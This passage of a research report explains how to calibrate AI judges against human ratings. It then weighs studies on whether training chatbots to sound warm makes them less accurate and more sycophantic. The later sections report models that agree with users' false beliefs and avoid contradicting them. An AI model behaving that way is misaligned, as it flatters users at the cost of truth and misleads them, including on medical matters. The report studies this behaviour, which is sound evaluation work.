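| Intraclass correlation, chatbot averages, ignoring inflation | Empathy | Four judges | .84 to .91 | – | Badawi and colleagues |
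| Same | Helpfulness, defined as relief of distress | Four judges | .73 to .90 | – | Badawi and colleagues |
| Intraclass correlation, chatbot averages, counting inflation | Empathy | Four judges | .29 to .50 | – | Badawi and colleagues |
| Same | Helpfulness, defined as relief of distress | Four judges | .39 to .74 | – | Badawi and colleagues |
| Correlation, single dialogues | Empathy, Japanese medical dialogues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | .46 to .72 (undefined for o3-pro) | – | She and colleagues |
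| Correlation, single answers | Hallucinations | Five judges | .24 | .36 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Same | Task quality | Five judges | .42 | .47 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Correlation, model averages | Responsiveness | Three judges from 2026 | .59 | – | *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* |
| Percentage agreement | Better of two outputs, mental health | Judge from 2024 or earlier | 60% | 72% | *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* |
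| Same | Better of two outputs, dietetics | Judge from 2024 or earlier | 64% | 75% | *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* |

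## How can the judges be calibrated?

Agreement figures from one study rarely carry over to another judge, rubric or kind of reply, so a developer has to calibrate each judge on replies like the ones it will score.

### A procedure for one judge

For an empathy judge, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect an anchor set. People score a sample of the chatbots' replies, using the judge's own rubric and scale.
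2. Set some of the anchors aside and use the rest to fit a correction that turns the judge's scores into predicted human scores.
3. Apply the correction to the anchors set aside and measure the remaining error.
4. Record the judge's version, its prompt and its scores for the anchors, then rescore the anchors regularly to check for drift.

The anchors should include bad replies as well as good ones, because a correction fitted only to good replies has to be extrapolated to bad ones. More than one person should score each reply, or the judges are calibrated to one rater's quirks.

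The anchors also have to resemble the replies the judge will score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges' severity shifted between the Brazilian and English essays by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The two sets differed in language, rubric and type of essay, so we can't tell which difference mattered most, but a correction fitted to one set would have been wrong for the other.

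### Four ways to fit a correction

Suppose people and an empathy judge score five replies from 1 to 10. The table shows their scores, followed by the judge's scores after each of four corrections. The last column is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human scores.

| Scores | A | B | C | D | E | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |
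| Judge, uncorrected | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2.61 |
| Mean offset | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.67 |
| Linear equating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.63 |

A mean offset shifts every score by the same amount. The judge averages 7 and the people average 5, so the correction subtracts 2.

Linear equating also matches the spread:

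corrected score = human average + (human standard deviation/judge's standard deviation) × (score − judge's average)

The standard deviations are 2.83 and 1.41, so the formula becomes 5 + 2 × (score − 7). A new reply with a score of 10 would get 11, which is off the scale, so the developer has to cap the results.

Isotonic regression fits the human scores as closely as possible without letting the fitted score fall as the judge's score rises. The judge scored reply C above reply B, but people scored B higher. The method can't reverse the judge's order, so it gives both replies the average of their human scores, 3.5.

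Equipercentile mapping replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank. The judge's second-lowest score is 6 and the second-lowest human score is 3, so a 6 becomes a 3. The method does not take into account which reply received which human score, so reply B ends up with reply C's human score.

Isotonic regression has the lowest error here, but with five replies it has nearly memorised the answers. Only replies left out of the fitting can show whether a correction works.

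### What calibration achieved on essays

Sunkavalli tested three of these methods on the Brazilian essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000. He randomly selected up to 100 anchors, fitted a correction for each judge, measured the judge's error on 400 other essays and repeated this 200 times. Averaged over the judges, the error was 191 points without calibration. With 100 anchors, it fell to 160 with a mean offset, 154 with linear equating and 178 with equipercentile mapping. The gap between 160 and 154 could be due to chance.

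The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180. The uncalibrated judges had a larger error. Even with an error of 154, the judges account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human scores, though some of the remaining variation is noise in the human scores.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile mapping to overfitting, but the judges' low correlation with people may explain it better. When a correction gives a judge the same average and spread as the human raters, the expected error is:

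human standard deviation × √(2(1 − r))

The straight line with the smallest possible error does better:

human standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

The judges' average correlation, r, was about .52. With that value, the first formula gives an error of 177 points, almost exactly the figure reported for equipercentile mapping, and the second gives 154, almost exactly the figure reported for linear equating. The audit's linear method was therefore probably a best-fit line, which multiplies the slope in the equating formula by r. Equipercentile mapping would have done about as badly even with unlimited anchors, because it gives the judges' scores the same spread as human scores, although they only partly track human judgement.

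But a best-fit line pulls scores towards the average, so it underestimates how many replies are excellent or terrible. Which error matters more depends on how the developer uses the scores, as the results for a pass mark of 600 show. The table gives these results for Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, as percentages of all essays.

| Correction | Failed, but passed by people | Passed, but failed by people | Total misclassified |
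|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset or linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% | 28% |

An offset more than halved the number of mistakes but still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Equipercentile mapping misclassified slightly more essays, but its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was right, whereas the offset's was 6 percentage points too high. Equipercentile mapping might therefore suit a developer who reports only the share of replies that pass, but it might not suit one who blocks individual replies.

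Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration. Nova Lite's scores correlated least with people's scores, so other judges may do somewhat better.

### How many anchors are enough?

With a mean offset, the error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A simple formula reproduces these figures:

error = s × √(1 + 1/n)

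Here n is the number of anchors, and s, about 159 points, is how much the judge and the people still differ on single essays after the offset is exactly corrected. Adding anchors reduces only the 1/n term, so each extra anchor soon makes little difference.

Ten anchors are still too few for comparing averages. The uncertainty in the offset is s/√n, or about 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100. A 50-point error adds little to the 159-point scatter of single essays, but it shifts every essay's score by the same amount, so averaging over thousands of essays doesn't reduce it.

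### Checking for drift

To detect a change in the judge, the developer can rescore the same anchors and compare each new score with the old one. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error:

t = average change/(standard deviation of the changes/√m)

Here m is the number of anchors, and a t above about 2 or below about −2 signals a shift. Suppose an update lowers scores by 19 points on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 47. With 20 anchors, t is −1.8, so the developer would probably miss the shift, but with 100 anchors, t is −4.0, which is enough to detect it.

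Sunkavalli found much the same when he tried this on the five updates in the audit. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, and it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. The smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less efficient, with a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 using 20 essays.

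The test needs no new human ratings. If it detects a shift, the developer can fit a new correction to the existing human scores. For the two Sonnet versions, separate corrections based on 100 anchors reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average. However, any single recalibration could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Rescoring old replies can't show whether the judge misreads a new chatbot's style, so people have to score some of that chatbot's replies.

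### The many-facet Rasch model

A developer with several judges can estimate their severity together instead of fitting a correction for each one. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing organisations have long used for human examiners, does this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as:

log(P(c + 1)/P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability that a judge gives a reply the score c, and P(c + 1) is the probability of the next score up. The four terms on the right are:

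- θ, the quality of the reply
- ρ, the severity of the judge
- δ, the difficulty of getting high scores on the value being judged
- τ, the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1, which may be larger for some steps than for others

Suppose θ is 1.0, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and τ for the step from 3 to 4 is −0.3. The right-hand side is then 0.6, and e^0.6 is about 1.8, so the judge is about 1.8 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a more lenient judge with a ρ of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.6 and a 4 is about five times as likely as a 3. Because the model separates θ from ρ, it lets us compare replies that different judges scored, as long as the judges' work overlaps.

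Human ratings can also anchor the model. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied ratings of hateful comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises a group. They used human ratings to estimate the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties, held those values fixed, and then estimated the severity of nine AI models. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human did.

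However, one severity figure per model was not enough. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate adjustment for each model on each question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" but generally less likely than expected to label a comment as calling for violence or genocide. An AI judge could also need different corrections for different questions about empathy.

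The τ terms can expose faults in a scale. On the question about violence, the steps were in the wrong order, which can happen when judges rarely use the middle scores. The models agreed well with each other on that question, so an agreement statistic would not have revealed the fault. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring points on the scale.

### Why empathy and truthfulness don't fit in one Rasch model

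The equation uses the same θ for a reply whether the judge is scoring empathy, truthfulness or helpfulness. If δ is higher for truthfulness than for empathy, every reply is less likely to score well on truthfulness, but the order of the replies stays the same. The model therefore assumes that if one reply is more likely than another to score well on empathy, it is also more likely to score well on truthfulness.

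Suppose a warm, false reply gets 5 for empathy and 1 for truthfulness, and a cool, correct reply gets 1 and 5. With equal difficulties and a symmetrical scale, the model gives both replies the same θ and predicts a 3 for all four scores. Every prediction is off by 2 points, and the model's results no longer show the difference between empathy and truthfulness that the developer used separate judges to find.

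The gaps between actual and predicted scores, called residuals, can reveal the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch researchers treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured, and don't adjust the model to remove it. If several judges score the same replies higher on empathy and lower on truthfulness than predicted, empathy and truthfulness are probably separate qualities. If only one judge's scores fit badly, that judge is more likely to be the cause.

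A Rasch model can fit judges' ratings well overall and still fit them poorly on one value. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open models. Both looked fine on the usual overall checks. They called a rating task "hard" if its average residual was above the median for that group of raters. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, which is close to judging truthfulness, was hard in 75% of cases for the AI judges and 51% for people. Judging coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the AI judges and 57% for people.

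Giving each judge its own severity on each quality did not bring the two groups much closer, so some judges' strictness about consistency does not fully explain the mismatch. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Halo can instead make the model fit too well, because a judge's scores vary together more than the model predicts. Sunkavalli found this in the essay audit, where a fit statistic that should be near 1 ranged from .11 to .78. He therefore used the model only descriptively and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. A judge with strong halo could also make empathy and truthfulness look like one quality when they are not. Fitting a separate model to each value avoids assuming that they are one quality, and scoring each value in a separate call reduces the halo.

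### Learning from several questions: LLM-Rubric

The corrections so far use one score from one judge. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) instead used a judge's answers to nine questions to predict how satisfied a person would be with a chatbot. One question asked about satisfaction directly, and the others covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old.

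For each question, the judge gave a probability to every possible answer, such as 10% for a 1 and 40% for a 2. A small neural network, which Hashemi and colleagues call a calibration network, used all these probabilities to predict a particular human rater's answers. It had some weights shared by all raters and others specific to each rater, so it could learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or cares more about citations. The researchers trained it first on all nine questions and then on satisfaction alone.

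The training data were 741 ratings of artificial conversations about computer support. The table shows how well several methods predicted satisfaction, rated from 1 to 4, in 223 real conversations.

| Prediction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The average from the training data, every time | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's satisfaction score, uncalibrated | 0.90 | .14 |
| Judge's satisfaction score, calibrated | 0.78 | .21 |
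| All nine questions, same weights for every rater | 0.60 | .20 |
| All nine questions, with weights for each rater | 0.42 | .35 |

Calibrating the satisfaction score alone barely beat guessing the average. Adding the other questions helped much more, and so did learning each rater's habits. A developer can't use those habits to predict the ratings of people outside the training data, so the fourth row is the better guide for that purpose.

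The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported errors and correlations are inconsistent. Predictions that correlate at .35 with a set of ratings can't have an error below about 94% of the ratings' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is near 0.82, the error should be at least 0.77, but the reported error is 0.42. The results for the artificial conversations have the same problem. This may be because the correlations were averaged over smaller groups of ratings. Both measures improved, so the evidence that there was a gain is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

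### Choosing judges for each reply: Jury-on-Demand

Jury-on-Demand, a system from the bank Wells Fargo, combines several judges and changes the combination for each text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The researchers started with ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each judge, they trained a model to predict from features of the text, such as its length and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to the human score. The system then picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

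Li and colleagues measured agreement with human raters by Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of replies the system and the raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One task was to judge whether answers were supported by retrieved documents, which is close to truthfulness. On this task, Jury-on-Demand scored .68, the best single judge .63, and a plain average of all ten judges .58. A weighted average with fixed weights scored .65, so most of the gain over the plain average did not require a new jury for each text.

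In a separate experiment, the team applied isotonic regression to each judge's scores before building the jury. The jury's tau rose from .67 to .69 on the document task but fell from .49 to .46 on judging whether summaries were complete. On one set of summaries, the tau for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fell from .62 to .54, because the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores from one judge, so the drop probably came from new ties. For some weak judges, it gave every reply the same score, which left no ranking to measure.

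### Human-rated examples in the prompt

A developer can also put human-scored replies in the judge's prompt as examples of how people use the scale. Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with other fixes on their health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the languages in which the judges had agreed least with people. The table shows each judge's correlation with the human scores over four rubrics, using the best version of each fix.

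| Judge | No repair | Up to three rated examples per prompt | Fine-tuning on human ratings | Fine-tuning, then training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | .106 | .184 | .127 | .136 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .124 | .166 | .164 | .155 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | .011 | .019 | .098 | .107 |

Examples helped Sarvam-M most, made little difference to Aya, and for Gemma worked about as well as fine-tuning. They also cost much less than training a model. But even the best correlation is low, and Hashemi and colleagues found no significant gain from examples in a pilot with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer should therefore test examples before relying on them.

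Mukherjee and colleagues then took the Sarvam-M judge from the last column and rescaled its scores to match human anchors, fitting a separate straight line for each rubric. Its correlation fell from .136 to .063 with 10 anchors and .112 with 40, and rose only to .144 with 160. A trained Sarvam-M judge given three human-rated examples instead reached .184. That is no higher than the untrained model reached with examples, but the trained judge improved on all four rubrics, including completeness, where the untrained one did not.

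Fine-tuning mostly changed how widely the judges spread their scores. The three judges' average spread rose from about a third of the human spread before training to slightly more than the human spread after both stages. Their rankings of the answers moved much less towards the human ranking, so a developer who checked only the spread would overestimate how closely the judges matched humans.

### Errors in level and errors in ordering

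Rescaling helped in the essay audit but did little in the Indian study because the two studies measured different things. Sunkavalli measured the distance between the judge's score and the human score. Much of that distance arose because most judges scored too low, which an offset can correct. Mukherjee and colleagues measured correlation, which depends largely on whether the judge ranks replies in the right order and doesn't change when the same offset is added to every score.

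Adjusting a judge's scores by a mean offset or an upward-sloping straight line never changes how it ranks replies. Isotonic regression and equipercentile mapping can create ties but can't reverse the order of two replies. Rescaling changed the correlation in the Indian study only because the correlation pooled scores from four rubrics, each rescaled with its own line. A line fitted to ten answers can easily have the wrong slope, which explains why small anchor sets made the results worse.

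Correcting the order in which a judge ranks responses requires more information than a single score. Rated examples give the judge more information about the standard, while LLM-Rubric uses answers to other questions and Jury-on-Demand uses other judges. Isotonic regression had mixed results in Jury-on-Demand because it cannot reverse the order of two scores, and Kendall's tau measures only order.

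The right fix therefore depends on how the scores are used. A developer who applies a pass mark or reports an average needs the scores to be at the right level. An offset doesn't help a developer who uses a single judge to pick the best of eight replies, because it doesn't change which reply scores highest. If both the level and the ranking matter, the developer should improve the prompt first and fit the correction afterwards, because a new prompt can change the judge's severity. The examples in the prompt should not also serve as anchors, because the judge would then have seen some of the answers.

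### Calibration does not set the weights

Matching an empathy judge to human empathy ratings, or a truthfulness judge to checked facts, is an empirical task, and a developer can test the result on new replies. An anchor set can't determine how much empathy should make up for a loss of truthfulness, because that isn't an empirical question.

In the earlier example, system P averaged 4 out of 5 for empathy and 0.70 for truthfulness, while system Q averaged 3 and 0.92. If both judges are perfectly calibrated and the truthfulness score is the share of correct answers, P is one point more empathetic but gives 22 more wrong answers per 100. More anchors would make these figures more precise but would not show which system is better.

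A developer could ask people for overall ratings and learn from them how much weight to give each judge's score, as LLM-Rubric does. The weights would reflect how those raters trade one quality against another, which is useful for predicting satisfaction. But a chatbot shouldn't necessarily make the same trade-offs, because people may be satisfied with a comforting answer whose error they haven't noticed.

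Raters also differ, partly in which qualities matter to them. Hashemi and colleagues tested how well the network could predict satisfaction when it also received each rater's own answers to the other eight questions. The correlation was .58 with the same weights for everyone, .65 after a correction for how each rater used the satisfaction scale, and .72 when the network could also weight the qualities differently for each person. A developer who averages the raters is therefore still deciding whose priorities count.

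The developer can at least state the choice in terms that other people can dispute. P is better only if one point of empathy is worth more than 22 extra wrong answers in every 100. A company might reject that trade-off for medical advice and accept it for a chatbot that discusses films. The figure of 22 depends on accurate scores. If the empathy judge has scored P alone half a point too high, P's real lead is half a point, and the trade-off becomes 44 extra wrong answers in every 100 for a full point of empathy.

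## Can separate judges show whether warmth costs truthfulness?

If a developer makes a chatbot warmer, an empathy judge should show a gain, and a separate truthfulness judge should show whether the chatbot also became less truthful. Two research teams have run versions of this test and disagree. The teams used different controls for the warm models and different methods of scoring truthfulness.

### The claim

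Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that all five made more factual mistakes. *Nature* published the paper in April as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The July 2025 preprint had a less hedged title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 1,617 conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite their 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts. After training on the new replies, the models answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (part of a test called MASK). GPT-4o graded the answers.

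Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which mostly fits the harder conditions. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) restated the top of that range as "up to 30% less accurate". The table gives the preprint's figures for each model, averaged over the four tests.

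| Model | Accuracy lost, question alone | With sadness | With sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Every model lost accuracy. When the user sounded sad, the loss was larger only in the Llama and Qwen models, and it was smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

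Any training on these conversations might have done similar damage, whatever the tone. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. The cold replies would probably have inherited any factual errors from the warm rewriting, so such errors are an unlikely cause of the warm models' losses.

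But cold training is not a neutral comparison, because terse, direct replies may improve accuracy, which could hide damage from the conversations themselves. Consistent with this, cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points. The GPT-4o comparison is also weaker than the others, because the cold version had a lower learning rate than the warm one and may have changed less.

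### A neutral control

A team based mainly at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They prepared three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The neutral version kept the original replies, the warm version used the Oxford team's rewriting instructions, and the adaptive version matched the tone to the type of question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on each version. The paper counts these as three model families, although DeepSeek built its 8B model on Qwen3.

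The INSAIT team tested the models on 11 datasets. The table shows the change from the original model on six of them, in percentage points except in the last row.

| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen3, neutral | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
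| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Counselling empathy, 1 to 5 | −0.22 | +0.81 | −0.91 | +0.05 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

The neutral control splits each warm model's loss into two parts:

warm − original = (neutral − original) + (warm − neutral)

The total change is the effect of the conversations plus the effect of the warm rewriting. For Llama on TriviaQA, the conversations lowered the score by 2 points and the warm rewriting lowered it by another 4, for a total loss of 6. For DeepSeek, the conversations lowered the score by 14 points and the warm rewriting raised it by 9.

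Outside the counselling test, warm models scored higher than their neutral twins in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in 3. On these tests, warmth did not consistently lower scores beyond the drop caused by the training data.

That result doesn't invalidate the cold control, which the INSAIT paper does not discuss. The INSAIT team used almost ten times as many conversations and, for the open models, twice the learning rate, so their training may have done more general damage. With the Oxford team's lighter training, most of the harm may have come from the warmth rather than from the conversations themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

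The last row shows that empathy scores need a neutral control too. The warm version scored barely higher than the original Qwen3, but it scored 0.96 points higher than the neutral version because ordinary ShareGPT training had made that version sound much less empathetic.

### Evidence that warmth does have a cost

A system prompt can make a model warmer without any training, so the training data can't explain the resulting changes in its scores. When the INSAIT team gave Llama 8B the Oxford team's warmth instructions as a prompt, its score fell by 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA, and its score on a test of medical reasoning halved. GPT-4o mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA. But Llama gained 26 points in mathematics, and GPT-4o mini's honesty score on MASK rose from 12% to 44%. The preprint found similarly mixed effects. On plain questions, a warm prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy by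 4.4 points and lowered Qwen-32B's by 4.1.

The INSAIT team also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm training on this set did much less damage overall, but it lowered the MASK honesty score in all three models, by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen3. Models trained with an adaptive tone were more honest than the warm ones in every case. This is the paper's best evidence that applying warmth everywhere is harmful. But the experiment had no neutral version, and GPT-4o wrote the warm and adaptive replies separately, so they may differ in more than tone.

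In a single preliminary run, the team used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy, as scored by a small judge model, GLM-4-9B. The counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while the TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. MASK has only 125 questions, so its drop represents seven or eight answers. The team did not train a comparison model with an equally strong reward for something other than empathy.

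Two other papers connect warmth with sycophancy without fine-tuning a model. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, while it was running. Adding warmth barely changed its sycophancy score, from 85.0 to 84.5, though a score that high had little room to rise. Reducing sycophancy to 46.0 cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. With a method designed to separate the two traits, warmth fell only to 43.0, with sycophancy near 51.5, so the traits overlapped in this model but could be partly separated.

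In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters sided with users more often. Yet most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when answering as a plain assistant. A program detected agreement by looking for keywords, a method that can misread a reply that sympathises first and disagrees later.

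### The same tests, scored differently

Both teams used the same four tests of factual accuracy and honesty, but they did not measure the same thing with them.

| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues | INSAIT team |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Free answer, which GPT-4o accepts if any part of it is right | Free answer, which must match a listed answer |
| TruthfulQA | Free answer, graded by GPT-4o | Choice between two answers |
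| MedQA | Free answer to a question about a relative, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice |
| MASK | Whether the reply rejects a conspiracy theory; a refusal counts as correct | Whether the reply contradicts what the model otherwise states it believes |

Multiple-choice tests could miss a loss of truthfulness caused by warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that four of their five warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though all five lost accuracy in conversation. A model may correctly answer a quiz question about whether antibiotics act on viruses and still avoid contradicting a guilty son on the same point. Multiple-choice tests can also show a loss of truthfulness where there is none. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided the format because warm training makes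 models worse at following it.

Exact matching has a similar problem, because a chatty answer can contain the right fact in words that the program doesn't recognise. Some of the warm models' losses on TriviaQA may therefore be correct answers marked wrong for their format. The lenient GPT-4o grader avoids this, but it favours long answers, which have more chances to include something correct. The warm models in the Oxford study wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Length explains little of their average rise in errors, though, since adjusting for it reduced the rise only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

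The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score more than training does. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on GSM8K in the preprint, which asked it to reason step by step. The same model scored 39% in the INSAIT study, where the basic prompt asked for direct and concise answers. The warm prompt raised that to 65%, and the team suggests that the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. The 14-point fall after neutral training may therefore be partly due to the model writing out less of its working rather than becoming worse at mathematics.

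The INSAIT results also can't show whether warmth increases sycophancy. The test used opinion questions on politics, philosophy and language research, and all three original models sided with the user at least 93% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. Ibrahim and colleagues instead had users state false answers to factual questions.

A different concern with the Oxford study is that its GPT-4o grader may have wrongly rejected more warm replies than original ones. The grader agreed with one human rater on 90% of a sample of replies and with a second on 86%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 96%. The preprint gives these figures for warm and original replies together. The grader's mistakes could account for much of a 7-point gap if most were rejections of correct warm answers, but for almost none of it if they were spread evenly. Some older judges rejected correct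 answers just because they sounded unsure, so tone might sway this grader too. Separate agreement figures for warm and original replies would show whether it does.

Refusals could also distort the comparison, because the MedQA scores exclude them. Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before warm training and 50 afterwards. The warm version therefore answered 583 more prompts, about 4% of the total, and these may have been harder. Even if it got all of them wrong, that would explain at most about 4 percentage points of its drop in MedQA accuracy. GPT-4o refused about equally often before and after warm training, and its accuracy still fell.

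### Scoring empathy

The INSAIT team used GPT-4o to rate the empathy of replies to counselling questions on a scale of 1 to 5. They wrote five versions of the judge's prompt and kept the one whose scores agreed best with human ratings (weighted kappa = .76). The test has 367 entries but only 100 different questions, so some questions count several times.

On this test, Qwen3's empathy score fell by 0.39 points after warm training on the smaller, better-matched dataset. Much of that fall may have come from the dataset rather than the warm training, because the adaptive version also lost 0.26 points.

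The team then tried six empathy evaluators on a different set of questions, and five of them ranked the warm Qwen3 above both the original and the adaptive version. GPT-4o was one of the five, using the same prompt as before, so a change of judge can't explain its reversal. The questions had changed, from mental-health problems to everyday troubles and factual queries with some emotion added. (This assumes that both tests used the same warm Qwen3, as the paper implies.)

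Four of the six evaluators were small models that the team trained on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings. All four are based on DeBERTa, a language model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. The first estimates the probability that a reply belongs to each of five empathy levels, then averages the levels, weighted by those probabilities. The second predicts the human rating by regression. The third is also trained to rank more empathetic rewrites above less empathetic ones, and the fourth is trained the same way, but with compressed target scores. The other two evaluators were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For reference, the team included SocioT, the automatic warmth measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. It compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said".

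The table shows Qwen3's scores on the everyday questions and how often each evaluator agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic.

| Evaluator | Possible scores | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, warm | Agreement, replies of similar length | Agreement, empathetic or short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 0 to 1 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 61% | 91% |
| Regression | No fixed limits | 0.851 | 0.856 | 58% | 97% |
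| Regression with ranking | No fixed limits | 1.233 | 1.299 | 58% | 98% |
| The same, compressed targets | Cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 60% | Almost 100% |
| SocioT | No fixed limits | 0.012 | 0.015 | 51% | 12% |

The same replies score 0.71 with one evaluator and 1.23 with another, so scores can be compared only within a row. Even within rows, the gains are tiny. GPT-4o's rise of 0.015 is 0.06 points on its original five-point scale, much smaller than the 0.39-point fall in counselling. Five of six evaluators ranked warm training highest, but that count overstates the support for it because the result in Qwen3's case was a near-tie.

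The agreement figures come from a study in which people rated single replies without seeing the alternatives. Gemini scored .80, the best dedicated evaluator .78 and SocioT .31, each averaged over an easy task and a hard one. In the easy task, nearly every evaluator could tell an empathetic reply from a short neutral one. In the hard task, where the two replies had similar length and content, no evaluator agreed with people more than 61% of the time, and chance agreement is about 50%. Part of the disagreement may come from the human ratings, because only three to five people rated each reply and different people rated the two replies in a pair.

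SocioT's .31 comes from a strong bias toward short replies, which led it to choose the short neutral reply in most of the easy pairs. Since the warm models in the Oxford study wrote shorter replies, length could explain some of their rise on SocioT. Cheung and Yang divide the score by length for this reason. Still, the models probably did become warmer, because people who compared the replies for Ibrahim and colleagues also found the warm models warmer.

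### Which claims survive a change of judge?

Both teams found that models trained on warm ShareGPT replies were usually less accurate than the originals. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA and MASK, the INSAIT team's warm models scored lower in every comparison except Qwen3 on MASK, or 11 of 12. The drop in accuracy appears whether GPT-4o grades free answers or a program checks fixed ones. Warm training also made Llama and DeepSeek sound more empathetic, according to all six evaluators and the counselling judge. Whether it did the same for Qwen3 depends on the questions and the comparison used.

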